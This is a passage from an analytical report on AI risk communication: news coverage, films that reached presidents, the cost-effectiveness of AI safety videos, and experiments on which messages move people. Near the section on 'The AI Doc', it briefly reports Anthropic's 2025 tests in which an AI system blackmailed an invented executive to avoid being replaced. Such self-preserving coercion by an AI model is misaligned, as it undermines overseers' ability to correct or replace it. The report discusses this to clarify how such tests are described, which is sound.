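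Some of this gap is probably due to length. The median YouTube transcript had 3,228 words, the median news article 898 and the median TikTok video 228. A longer item has more chances to mention a risk. Length would also help to explain why YouTube videos could be cheerful in tone and still full of warnings, and why 31 percent of them explained how language models generate text while almost no TikTok videos did. If length matters this much, a two-hour podcast should have room for many of the qualifications that a short clip leaves out.

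Podcasts and television commentary are harder to count than newspapers, because researchers need transcripts. Zhou and colleagues had to download the YouTube and TikTok videos and transcribe them with software, and they lost more than a thousand videos to technical faults, privacy settings or a lack of usable speech. The coding was also imperfect, with a score of 0.74 for risks in a hand check of 100 items. The results may not apply to other AI risks, because a TikTok user who is relaxed about asking a chatbot for medical advice may still worry about extinction.

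Newspapers also gave relatively more space than Twitter to the parts of AI systems, such as smart-home devices, while Twitter gave more to issues such as European law. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) compared 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 with about 1.4 million tweets from verified accounts. The researchers used software to group words that people use in similar contexts, and labelled the groups themselves.

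Existential risk also looked different on Twitter and in newspapers. The group of words labelled "existential risk" came from Twitter and included "singularity" and "wipe out". The closest newspaper group included "doomsday", "campaign to stop" and "autonomous weapons", which suggests that newspapers often approached the subject through campaigns against military robots. This evidence is weak because Anthis and colleagues list only some of the groups and chose the labels themselves. The tweets also end on 20 April 2023, a month after the pause letter and before the extinction statement.

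Academic writing covers a wider range of risks than the news does. In the MIT repository, 71 percent of the papers mention malicious use of AI, and even misinformation, which ranks last of the seven categories, appears in 46 percent. In the news, misinformation ranked above privacy and over-reliance on AI. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* concludes that journalists prefer tangible social harms, while researchers pay more attention to technical failures. That is probably right, but the comparison exaggerates the gap because the repository consists of papers that try to list every risk, while a reporter usually writes about one event.

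### From a post to a headline to a journal

A September 2026 warning passed through several of these media, starting with the post by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger. Axios covered the post along with the suspicion that it was marketing. Another outlet's headline, apparently about the same episode, read "AI could 'kill all humans' within next decade, researchers warn". It kept the word "could" and the decade but left out Hubinger's odds of more than 10 percent, so people who read only the headline couldn't tell how likely the researchers thought this was.

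*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, a paper that criticises what it calls corporate alarmism, lists the headline with five others to show that future catastrophe has become prominent in public portrayals of AI. Six headlines can't establish that, since anyone could have collected six frightening ones in 2018. But the claim may well be true for 2026. The counts end in October 2024, well before the Hugging Face attack and the public warnings from Anthropic's staff, so the 7 percent figure doesn't measure today's coverage.

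### What people read and believe

Content analyses measure what outlets publish, which can differ a lot from what people read. Allaham and colleagues could download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, largely because of paywalls and missing pages. Their sample therefore includes little from subscription newspapers, which many officials probably read. They also weighted every article equally, regardless of how many people read it. If alarming stories attract more readers, as the Guardian writer mentioned earlier found with his own two articles, then what the average person reads will be more alarming than what the average newspaper publishes.

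Readers don't necessarily believe what they read. Existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in the 2025 Seismic poll, two years after the wave of headlines about extinction. Anthis and colleagues interviewed AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. One of them said he stops listening when he hears "catastrophic" or other "big sounding words".

Some people may conclude the opposite of what a warning's author intended. Anthis and colleagues point out that when someone argues for strict rules because superintelligence is coming, investors may hear only that superintelligence is coming. Their example is Sam Altman, who has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky with a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. Researchers doing a content analysis would code Yudkowsky's writing as a warning, but it seems to have encouraged at least one reader to build the technology.

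## Do films, documentaries and online video reach policymakers?

A few films and online stories about dangerous technology have reached the most powerful people in government, and in one case a new policy followed. But officials were often already working on the problem, and people who retell these episodes tend to leave that out. Views and minutes watched are easy to count for works aimed at a mass audience, but hardly anyone has measured what viewers did afterwards.

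### WarGames and Reagan's computer security directive

On Saturday 4 June 1983, President Ronald Reagan watched WarGames at Camp David. In the film, a teenager hacks into a military computer, thinks he is playing a game, and nearly starts a nuclear war. *Dark Territory*, Kaplan's history of cyber war, reports that Reagan retold the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress at a White House meeting the following Wednesday. He then asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether it could really happen, and a week later Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think." On 17 September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, the first White House directive to cover what people later called cyber warfare.

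This is strong evidence that a film put a subject on a president's agenda, since Reagan raised it himself in front of witnesses. The link to the directive is less certain. Kaplan writes that Reagan's question set off a series of memos, studies and working groups that led to it. A CIA routing sheet from 7 September 1983, which accompanies an early draft titled *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), partly supports him. According to the sheet, a White House staffer had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, almost three months after Reagan saw the film, so the film could have prompted its work. The sheet's author thought the new draft significantly changed the directive's scope by also covering computers, as we would expect if Reagan's question had mattered.

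But the routing sheet and the draft don't mention the film, and neither does the final text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). The final text gives other reasons for the policy, such as the merging of computers with telecommunications and foreign governments' extensive efforts to exploit both.

Specialists had also worried about the problem for years. The engineer Willis Ware warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a computer network. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had set up a Computer Security Center before Reagan saw the film. In the summer of 1983, investigators identified a group of Milwaukee teenagers who had broken into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory and elsewhere. Congress was interested too. GAO, its auditing agency,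 cites a House subcommittee's April 1984 report on computer security.

The film probably sped up a policy that officials already wanted, but had little effect on its content. The NSA prepared the early draft, and the final directive put the NSA's director in charge of securing the government's computers. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who had supplied Vessey's answer, oversaw the drafting and had once worked for the agency. In Kingdon's terms, Reagan's question opened a policy window for people who had a proposal ready. Congress thought the directive gave the NSA too much power and passed a bill to remove it. Kaplan writes that the issue then disappeared from high-level politics until the mid-1990s.

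Ware had also advised the film's screenwriters. They doubted that a hacker could reach a military computer over a public phone line, and he told them that officers who wanted to work from home at weekends left a connection open. So Ware's warning reached the president through a film, 16 years after he first published it. The warning stayed accurate because Ware had checked the plot, and Reagan's staff could then check it again.

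New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) also credits the film with the first federal law against hacking, and notes that lawmakers saw clips from it at hearings. This evidence is weaker, because a legislator may show a clip to explain a bill he already supports.

### Three other leaders' reactions

On 10 October 1983, four months after WarGames, Reagan watched The Day After, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. He wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". About six weeks later, ABC broadcast the film to some 100 million Americans. Admirers of the film often link it to the treaty Reagan signed in December 1987 to eliminate a class of nuclear missiles.

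The diary is good evidence of how Reagan felt, because he wrote it at the time and not for an audience, but it is weak evidence of a change in policy. In the same entry he concluded that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to prevent a nuclear war, both of which he already believed. The treaty came four years later, and in between a NATO exercise alarmed Soviet leaders and Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Kaplan dates Reagan's softer approach to his second term, especially after Gorbachev took over. The broadcast doesn't seem to have put much pressure on Reagan either, since surveys from before and after it found little change in Americans' views on nuclear policy.

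The evidence is weakest for Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. On the day President Biden signed his 2023 executive order on AI, the Associated Press reported that he had watched the film at Camp David. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and said that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. Reed's remark suggests Biden was already worried. The film came out in July 2023, after much of the work behind the order had begun, and nothing in the order seems to depend on the plot.

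AI 2027 is a long written scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published online in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI companies might automate their own research while the United States and China race each other. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it.

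Kokotajlo and his colleagues got a detailed argument to Vice President Vance within weeks. But when Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it had to, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. The scenario is a warning about where that reasoning could lead. Vance may have held this view before he read it, or the scenario may have made the race with China more vivid to him. The administration's later preference for voluntary agreements doesn't suggest that the scenario changed its policy.

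We know about these four cases because the leaders reacted. Nobody keeps a record of the films that had no effect on presidents, so we can't say how often a film has any. Two of the cases also involve Ronald Reagan, a former actor who loved films. According to New America, he took language for his 1983 missile defence speech from reports by a group of science fiction writers and aerospace professionals. Campaigners can't count on the next president being so receptive.

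### Slaughterbots and the language of fiction

Campaigners can show a film directly to policymakers. In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute and the computer scientist Stuart Russell released Slaughterbots, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones use facial recognition to find and kill people. Campaigners showed it at a United Nations meeting in Geneva where diplomats were discussing autonomous weapons.

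The diplomats had begun talks on autonomous weapons in 2014, three years before the film. The film did not lead quickly to a ban. In December 2023, six years after its release, the UN General Assembly voted to ask the Secretary-General for a report on the weapons. The film gave campaigners a memorable name for the danger, but countries that wanted to keep the option of having such weapons still objected.

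Fiction also influences how people talk about real systems, as the Skynet heading on the Air Force drone story showed. Such references may also affect opinions. In a survey experiment on "killer robots" published in 2018 by the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, people who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. This difference was larger when the questionnaire mentioned such films first. The films may not have caused the opposition, because people who dislike the idea of armed robots may also enjoy being scared by them. But the reminder was randomly assigned, so the result suggests that mentioning a film can bring out a fear in people who already know the story.

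### The AI Doc

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* is the most prominent documentary so far about the dangers and promise of AI. It opened at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2026, and Focus Features released it in March. Silverstein (2026), in *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, an article for the festival's website, describes how the film came about as co-director Daniel Roher was about to become a father. Roher interviewed more than 40 people, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and asked many of them whether this was a good time to have a child. Some warned of human extinction, and others promised that AI would make this the best time in history to be born.

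Roher and his co-director, Charlie Tyrell, didn't try to decide who was right, and they left the audience to decide what to do. The film's effect on policy is hard to predict because two viewers can both be moved by it and want opposite laws.

Published reactions to the film already differ widely. In *The One Movie You Have to See* (2026), Leah Siskind and Thomas Gormely of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, urged congressional staff to watch the film and praised its coverage of the whole debate. They highlighted the question of whether the most powerful AI models can stay in American hands. Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026) describes a panel of professors who discussed the film at the college in May. They thought it amplified the hype and anxiety that help AI companies win investment and contracts, and gave too little attention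 to present harms. One of them asked about inequality, which she said the AI race was making worse.

A recommendation to congressional staff doesn't show that any of them saw the film, let alone that it influenced a bill. Nobody seems to have surveyed audiences before and after they watched it. Most people who go to a cinema to see a documentary about AI are already curious about AI. The clearest way to measure the effect would be to give free tickets to a random half of a group of legislative staff, then compare what the two halves knew and worked on over the following months.

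The film also gave reviewers new chances to simplify. Silverstein writes that an AI system learned to blackmail a chief executive "because it feared it would be replaced." This seems to refer to tests that Anthropic published in 2025, in which the researchers invented the company, the executive and his secrets. The blackmail was still a worrying result, but Silverstein omits that it happened in a test and says the system felt fear, which the test couldn't show.

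### What is a minute of attention worth?

Online video produces better data than cinema, because platforms record how long people watch. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen, who are involved in funding such videos, used these data to compare about ten AI safety channels. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*, took their inspiration from GiveWell, an organisation that compares charities by how much good they do per dollar. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

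quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar = (views × length in minutes × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment) ÷ cost

The last three terms in the brackets are weights that somebody has to choose. Audience quality is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population, and higher for someone with more influence or a better chance of working on the problem. Fidelity measures how well a video conveys an important message, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, one of the first YouTubers to cover AI safety. If you value four minutes of somebody watching a video as much as one minute of them watching Miles, the video's fidelity is 0.25. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the message is to the one you most want people to hear. Someone who mainly wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety might give 0.5 to a video that calls for a pause,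 and −1 to one that calls for the fastest possible development.

A reader asked Abramovitch and Chen how their method would treat Writing Doom, a 27-minute film by Suzy Shepherd about television writers who are trying to write a plot about superintelligence. It had 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of it, the total is

507,000 × 27 × ⅓ = 4,563,000 minutes

The film's cost is unknown, so the reader used the $20,000 prize it had won instead. This gives about 228 minutes per dollar before any weighting. The figure would be 456 if the film cost $10,000, or 76 if Shepherd's unpaid time brought the cost to $60,000.

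Abramovitch and Chen estimate that good AI safety channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar. Advertisers who pay YouTube to promote a video get about 8 unadjusted minutes per dollar, about the same as for a Super Bowl advertisement. Paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar. Even if the estimates are wrong by a factor of five, a video that people choose to watch is probably a cheaper source of attention than advertising, and those people are also more likely to be listening.

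### How the weights decide the ranking

The weights can matter more than the viewing figures. Michaël Trazzi's YouTube channel, The Inside View, features interviews about AI safety. Abramovitch gave it a combined weight of 0.2, while Trazzi gave it 2.7 (6 for audience quality × 0.45 for fidelity × 1 for alignment). Applied to Writing Doom, these two weights give scores of 46 and 616 per dollar, the first far below a good channel's score and the second far above it. Trazzi has an obvious reason to rate his own channel highly, but his argument has some merit. He pointed out that a channel to which Abramovitch gave a much higher weight had republished one of his interviews.

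The weight for audience quality also depends on what the video is for. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a 12, compared with 4 for Rational Animations, a channel of animated explainers. He asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and all of them mentioned Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. But Abramovitch found most of these people at a venue and a social event in San Francisco that attract people interested in AI, so the survey mainly measures influence in that community. That makes it a sensible guide for a donor who wants to recruit researchers, but one who wants Congress to pass a law might prefer an audience of Ohio voters or legislative aides, and would then rank the channels differently.

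Abramovitch suggests that an audience consisting only of the US president could get a weight as high as 1 billion, the top of the scale. WarGames is 114 minutes long, so with full marks for fidelity and alignment, Reagan's viewing at Camp David would count as 114 billion quality-adjusted minutes, about 25,000 times the unweighted total for Writing Doom. That makes some sense, given what followed. But it also means that a tiny chance of reaching a president would outweigh everything else in the calculation, and nobody knows how to estimate that chance.

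The published figures also contained large errors, as Abramovitch and Chen had expected when they asked readers for corrections:

- Miles said they had overestimated his funding by a factor of 3.3 and left out his popular videos for another channel, Computerphile. By his count, they had understated his cost-effectiveness more than twelvefold. Chen replied that the cost was probably meant to include Miles's unpaid time.
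- Trazzi also posts short clips on TikTok. Abramovitch had estimated 18 minutes of viewing per dollar for them, and Trazzi's own data gave about 160.
- The Future of Life Institute's podcast received credit for 17 million views, which was the total for the institute's whole YouTube channel. About 12 million of those came from three films about killer drones and nuclear war.

Another reader, Michael Dickens, questioned whether minutes were the right measure, since the hundredth minute somebody watches probably matters far less than the first. He ranked the channels again by views per dollar, and Trazzi's short clips came first. Abramovitch replied by asking when anyone had ever acted on a video of less than a minute. Both points are plausible, and the viewing data can't settle the argument because they don't show what people do after watching.

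### Minutes watched and actions taken

Abramovitch agreed that his real aim was to get people to think, change careers, protest or write to the government. One reader compared viewer-minutes to the number of bednets a malaria charity hands out. The charity needs that number, but it wants to know how many cases of malaria the nets prevented.

Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, argues that funders should count actions instead. In May 2025, for example, the small channel Siliconversations published a video that urged viewers to email their representatives about AI, using a tool made by the campaign group ControlAI. Viewers sent more than 2,000 emails when the video had at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. ControlAI also worked with Rational Animations on a film that got 1.4 million views. At the same rate, the film would have produced 35,000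 emails, but Trazzi believes, from talking to people at both organisations, that it produced far fewer than the Siliconversations video did.

He thinks the difference arose because the Siliconversations video was entirely about sending the email, while general videos about AI risk tend to just have a link in the description. That is likely, although the two channels also have different audiences, and people who follow a small channel may already be keener to act. If he is right, a donor who paid for viewing time would have chosen the wrong video. It would also help explain why advertisements that only tell people to "regulate AI" might achieve little.

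But emails don't necessarily change policy, and the figures don't show how many legislators read them, whether the senders lived in competitive districts, or whether anybody in an office changed their plans. A legislator's staff can also recognise a campaign in which hundreds of people use the same tool. The earlier evidence that calls from constituents can affect state legislators gives some reason for hope, but calling takes more effort than sending an email, which the video promised would take 17 seconds.

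Trazzi also accepts that counting actions could be short-sighted, because a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years. He suggests extra weights for how original a video is and how neglected its role is. Both are reasonable, but each new weight gives people another way to move their favourite channel up the list.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to inform the public about extinction risk, measures changes of mind rather than viewing time. Its founder wrote in reply to Abramovitch and Chen that the group had surveyed people who saw its media work, and that on average 22 percent came to see AI as an existential risk and still did when asked later. He applied such rates to the group's whole audience and estimated that it had persuaded about 1.8 million people. Changes of mind are closer to what campaigners care about than viewing time, but the total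 depends on newspapers' circulation figures, which he admitted may be too high. The survey rates may also be too high for ordinary readers, who might skip an article that a survey participant pays attention to.

### AI in Context

The most successful channel of this kind is AI in Context, started in 2025 by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. The nonprofit hoped its first long video, a dramatic retelling of the AI 2027 scenario, would get 15,000 to 50,000 views. By December the video had 8.9 million. The second video, about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", had 2.7 million.

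80,000 Hours (2025) published an unusually open account of what its videos cost. The first took nine weeks and about $160,000, including staff time, and people watched it for 1.4 million hours. That is 11 cents per hour watched, or more than 500 minutes per dollar before weighting. The second took eleven weeks and about $174,000, and people watched it for 419,000 hours, at roughly 40 cents per hour. Viewers watched an average of about 10 minutes of the first video and more than 13 minutes of the second.

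The team attributes this success mostly to storytelling. They found a charming presenter, hired a film crew and kept testing different titles and thumbnails after each launch. The subject also helped, since the BBC World Service and another YouTuber had unusual success with videos about AI 2027. The organisation also promoted the video early on in its newsletter, which goes to 500,000 people. A channel that copied the production style without these advantages might get much less for its money, so the first video's 11 cents doesn't reliably predict what the next donor would pay.

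The team is much less sure how valuable an hour of watching is. It estimates that the hour is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. On those estimates, the first video cost between 33 cents and $33 per equivalent hour of reading. The team thinks even $33 compares well with its other programmes. But the comparison depends on reading the website being valuable, which is more plausible for someone choosing a career than for a campaign to change the law.

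80,000 Hours writes that it has no good data on who watches the videos or whether they change what viewers do. It also wants viewers to act but isn't sure what to ask of them. One reader, who works on evaluating animal charities, replied that her field has produced many documentaries without clear evidence that they are a cost-effective way to help animals.

The channel could cheaply test which request works best by making several versions of a video's ending, each with a different request and its own link, and showing each version to a random group of viewers. It could then compare the clicks, emails and course applications from each version, although finding out whether any legislator noticed would take much longer.

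## Which messages raise concern, and which move people to act?

Reading about extinction from AI makes people slightly more worried about it. But in experiments comparing many arguments, extinction has ranked last at making people want to act on AI, behind subjects such as jobs, children and the environment. Campaigners cite these results when they argue over whether to lead with existential risk or more immediate harms. The experiments are good evidence of what people say minutes after reading a short text, but much weaker evidence of what they would do during a long campaign.

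### Four experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) used news headlines to test how stories about extinction affect people's views of AI's other risks. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked Americans to choose between short messages about AI. In early 2026, Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, compared 11 arguments and invited people to sign a real petition. It describes the main findings in Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*. A fourth experiment compared stories about a single victim of AI with stories that used statistics.

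| Experiment | Participants | What they read | What the researchers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 people in the US and UK, in three experiments from February to June 2024 | Five headlines with short introductions, about extinction, present harms or benefits; a control group read none | Ratings of AI's risks and benefits | Extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point out of five |
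| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans, October 2025 | Sets of four messages, drawn from 18 | Which message in each set people found most and least compelling | Jobs first, children also high, existential risk last of six themes |
| Social Change Lab | 3,467 British adults, early 2026 | Arguments about 11 harms | Willingness to act, and signatures on a petition | Environment scored 100, jobs 58 and extinction 14; more than a quarter of participants signed |
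| Victim stories | 1,794 people in the US, UK and Australia | One short story about an AI risk | Concern before and after reading | All the stories raised concern, and those about one victim raised it more |

People who work in advocacy produced two of these studies. Trippenbach and Scala are at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, and their co-authors work for the campaign agency Blue State and a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. Social Change Lab raised money on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, by promising evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. Its founder used to work with the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion, and its director is a former head of policy and advocacy at Oxfam. Campaigners have a good reason to get the ranking right, because they would waste their own money on the wrong message, but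 they also have a reason to overstate how much they can learn from a survey about mobilising the public.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 an editorial in Nature told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, dates this complaint to the months before the Bletchley summit. Campaigners have made the same complaint. Alaphia Zoyab, who runs campaigns for the foundation Luminate, says in its *Move slow and fix things* that a narrow focus on the most advanced AI benefits only the big technology companies.

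The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms depends on several steps, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines separately. Critics say, for example, that such talk has produced hype and investment, but it may not have caused any rise in investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted investors, whose money then made more people worry about extinction. Even if extinction talk did bring in investment, it wouldn't necessarily have drawn attention away from present harms. The paper accepts that some distraction is possible, especially when a speaker discusses only imaginary future systems and plays down what existing ones do.

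Hoes and Gilardi tested the last step, but only for individual readers. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would read about different subjects in the same tone. On a five-point scale, extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't lower ratings for present harms. They raised those ratings by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by less in the third, where the rise was not statistically significant after correction.

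The closest thing to a distraction effect appeared in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments, and with that many tests some results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold for significance. In the larger third experiment, the same rating rose by 0.11 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The published p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so this result is hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points.

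The claim in their title that existential risk narratives "do not distract" is therefore slightly too strong, but a large immediate effect on readers looks unlikely. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present problems.

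Readers can worry about two risks at once, but governments may have to choose between them because legislatures have limited time and research funders have fixed budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that the headline experiments don't settle whether concern about extinction distracts institutions from other harms. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can hide harms that researchers have already documented. Testing that would require comparing how governments spent money and staff time before and after they became interested in extinction.

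### Why jobs came first in one study and not the other

Social Change Lab and Trippenbach et al. both found extinction in last place. They used different methods in different countries, so the result is probably not an accident of one survey. They disagree about jobs, partly because Trippenbach et al. ranked their messages using maximum difference scaling.

They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question displayed four of the 18 messages at random, and the person chose the most compelling and the least compelling. In its simplest form, a message's score is

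score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

If people see a message 100 times, choose it as the most compelling 40 times and as the least compelling 10 times, it scores 0.3. Each question makes people pick one winner and one loser, so the scores balance out around zero. Some messages have to score below zero even if all 18 would persuade people to act. Extinction messages ranked last because people found the alternatives more compelling, but the extinction messages may still have had an effect.

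Among 18- to 24-year-olds, existential risk came fourth of the six themes, although the paper's abstract says it performed worst across all demographics. One badly received message could also lower a whole theme's result. This happened to mental health, because of a line about an AI that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real.

Jobs came first in this test, but it had no message about the environment, which came first in Social Change Lab's test. If it had included one about water or electricity, jobs might have come second. Social Change Lab had no separate argument about children. It tested harm to relationships, which scored only 38, while all three of Trippenbach and colleagues' messages about children did well.

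The difference between finding a message compelling and acting on it may matter more. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find messages that would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but they asked people which messages were compelling. Their focus groups suggest why messages about jobs would be better at seeming compelling than at prompting action. People cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Social Change Lab found the same gap. Jobs were the harm people mentioned most often without prompting, but they ranked much lower for willingness to act.

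People are also poor judges of what will move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a trial of climate advertisements on 350,000 Facebook users. When the researchers asked people what kind of message would motivate them, they said a gentle and polite one, but urgent commands with pictures of climate damage produced the strongest results in the trial. People may also misjudge which subjects would motivate them.

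Other explanations for the disagreement are harder to rule out. One study took place in the United States and the other in Britain, where workers have more legal protection. The news may also have influenced the answers, so a ranking from one month may not hold in the next. Social Change Lab noticed that anger about child safety rose in its open-ended responses during the week when outrage peaked over people using the chatbot Grok to make fake nude images.

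### Concern, willingness and action

Concern is the easiest of the three to raise, but it doesn't separate the themes very well. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In their own survey of five countries, 57 percent were concerned about jobs and 60 percent about relationships. So people express about as much concern about loss of control, which came last in the message test, as about jobs and relationships, which did best. The polls were worded differently, but the figures are too similar for concern alone to explain the ranking.

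Respondents also lose nothing by saying that something is likely or worrying. *Effective AI Outreach*, an essay that argues for more public outreach, cites polls in which 22 percent of people thought extinction from AI was moderately likely within 50 years, while fewer than 10 percent of American adults worried a lot about AI. The essay argues that this gap is an opportunity because people who already believe in the danger need only a little information to start worrying. But many of the 22 percent may not have meant their answer very seriously.

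The experiment on victims measured only concern. It used pairs of stories about facial recognition errors, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the use of AI to design chemical weapons. In each pair, one story followed an individual victim and the other gave statistics about the size of the problem. The individual stories raised more concern, and a statistical analysis suggested that this was because participants found them more vivid. The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed, and it was the only one set in an imagined future. Extinction has had no victims yet, but a writer can still make a future catastrophe vivid by showing what it does to one person, although a nerve agent attack is easier to picture than the end of humanity.

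Vivid stories that raise concern don't necessarily move people to act. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,654 American parents to read a factual report on climate change, an AI-written letter in the voice of a person from the future, or a similar letter in the voice of their own future child. Both letters made the parents feel more for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on their support for climate policies or on how much they gave to an environmental charity.

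Social Change Lab came closest to measuring action on AI, because its participants could sign a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter did. That total covers all the arguments, so we can't tell how many signatures the extinction argument produced compared with the others. The scores of 100 and 14 come from the lab's index of how much each argument mobilises people, and they don't mean that the environmental argument produced seven times as many signatures. If each person read one argument, as the lab's proposal planned, only about 300 people read each. A sample of that size is enough to separate the top of the list from the bottom, but probably not to settle the order in the middle.

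Signing the petition was a real action, but it was also very easy, because the petition was one click away for people already taking a survey about AI. Hoes and Gilardi also list signing a petition among their 19 outcomes, but their article concentrates on risk ratings and doesn't discuss the result. The main danger, as Social Change Lab acknowledged in its funding proposal, is that messages which work in a controlled setting might not mobilise anyone outside it.

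None of these experiments could measure the effect of repeating a message. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* has the same limitation. It tested how people in Britain reacted to a single news article about a protest and found weak average effects, but it leaves open whether the effects of many articles add up or fade. The message that AI could cause extinction has been in the news since 2023, so people in the later experiments had already heard some version of it, and the surveys measured the effect of one more exposure. A message about AI's use of water may have done better partly because it was newer to them.

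### Why might extinction fail to mobilise people?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons. People avoid thinking about their own death, and they defend their existing beliefs when reminded of it. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself seems unrealistic. They also pay more attention to information they can connect with their own lives, which is hard to do with a machine takeover.

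These effects come from psychology research, but the paper doesn't test whether any of them caused extinction's low score. The first fits the paper's results badly. The messages about weapons of mass destruction also concerned mass death, and they did moderately well. The authors think messages about children did well partly because of the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, which are a forceful reminder of death for parents. The idea of human extinction doesn't always put people off, either. In a survey of British adults, 58 percent named climate change among the likeliest causes of human extinction in the next century, and 9 percent named AI. Yet climate change has inspired one of the largest protest movements in the world.

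Misjudging exponential growth could explain why people doubt that AI will become dangerous soon. But readers don't need to calculate a growth rate to understand a short message that says AI could kill everyone, so misjudging growth could at most explain why they don't believe it.

Personal connection is the most plausible of the three, since jobs and children are closer to most people's lives than superintelligence is, but it can't be quite right as stated. Messages about children also did well among people who aren't parents, and Social Change Lab found that concern for others was correlated with action. The letters from a future child were about as personal as a message about a distant risk can be, but they didn't change what parents gave or supported. Trippenbach and colleagues anticipate the objection that people protested against nuclear war without having lived through one. They reply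 that millions of people in 1983 remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

A simpler explanation is that most people think extinction is unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi's participants judged existential outcomes much less likely than present harms, but about equally serious if they happened. People with those beliefs would sensibly spend their time on present harms. If this is the main obstacle, campaigners need better evidence and more credible messengers, and avoiding the subject won't help.

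Messages about extinction may also frighten people when anger is what moves them to act. Social Change Lab reports that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. The lab randomised arguments, not emotions, so people who were already inclined to act may have been angrier. The finding also matches the lab's earlier view, as it had put anger first in a list of five ingredients of a successful movement in Waging Nonviolence (2025). Still, if anger does move people to act, that would help explain why local campaigns against data centres, which have an identifiable company to be angry with, have attracted so many more people. Seattle's city council received more than 96,000 emails before it adopted a moratorium.

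### When extinction did recruit people

Warnings about extinction can move people to act. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face hack. They reached 681 in the week when the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned about extinction.

PauseAI supplied these figures, and signing up to volunteer isn't the same as volunteering. Coxon's warning also had advantages over a survey message, because it came from somebody who had quit a job at a leading company and it followed an incident that made the danger look less hypothetical. But it was a warning about extinction, and it produced far more sign-ups than the hack alone.

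This doesn't contradict the experiments, because they measure the average person's response. If a million people heard Coxon's warning, and the real number is probably far higher, the 681 volunteers were fewer than one in a thousand of them. An experiment with 300 people would most likely include no one who would volunteer. A message can therefore come last in a survey and still be the best way to find a few hundred people who will give up their weekends.

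### Do people who join over nearby harms come to support limits on advanced AI?

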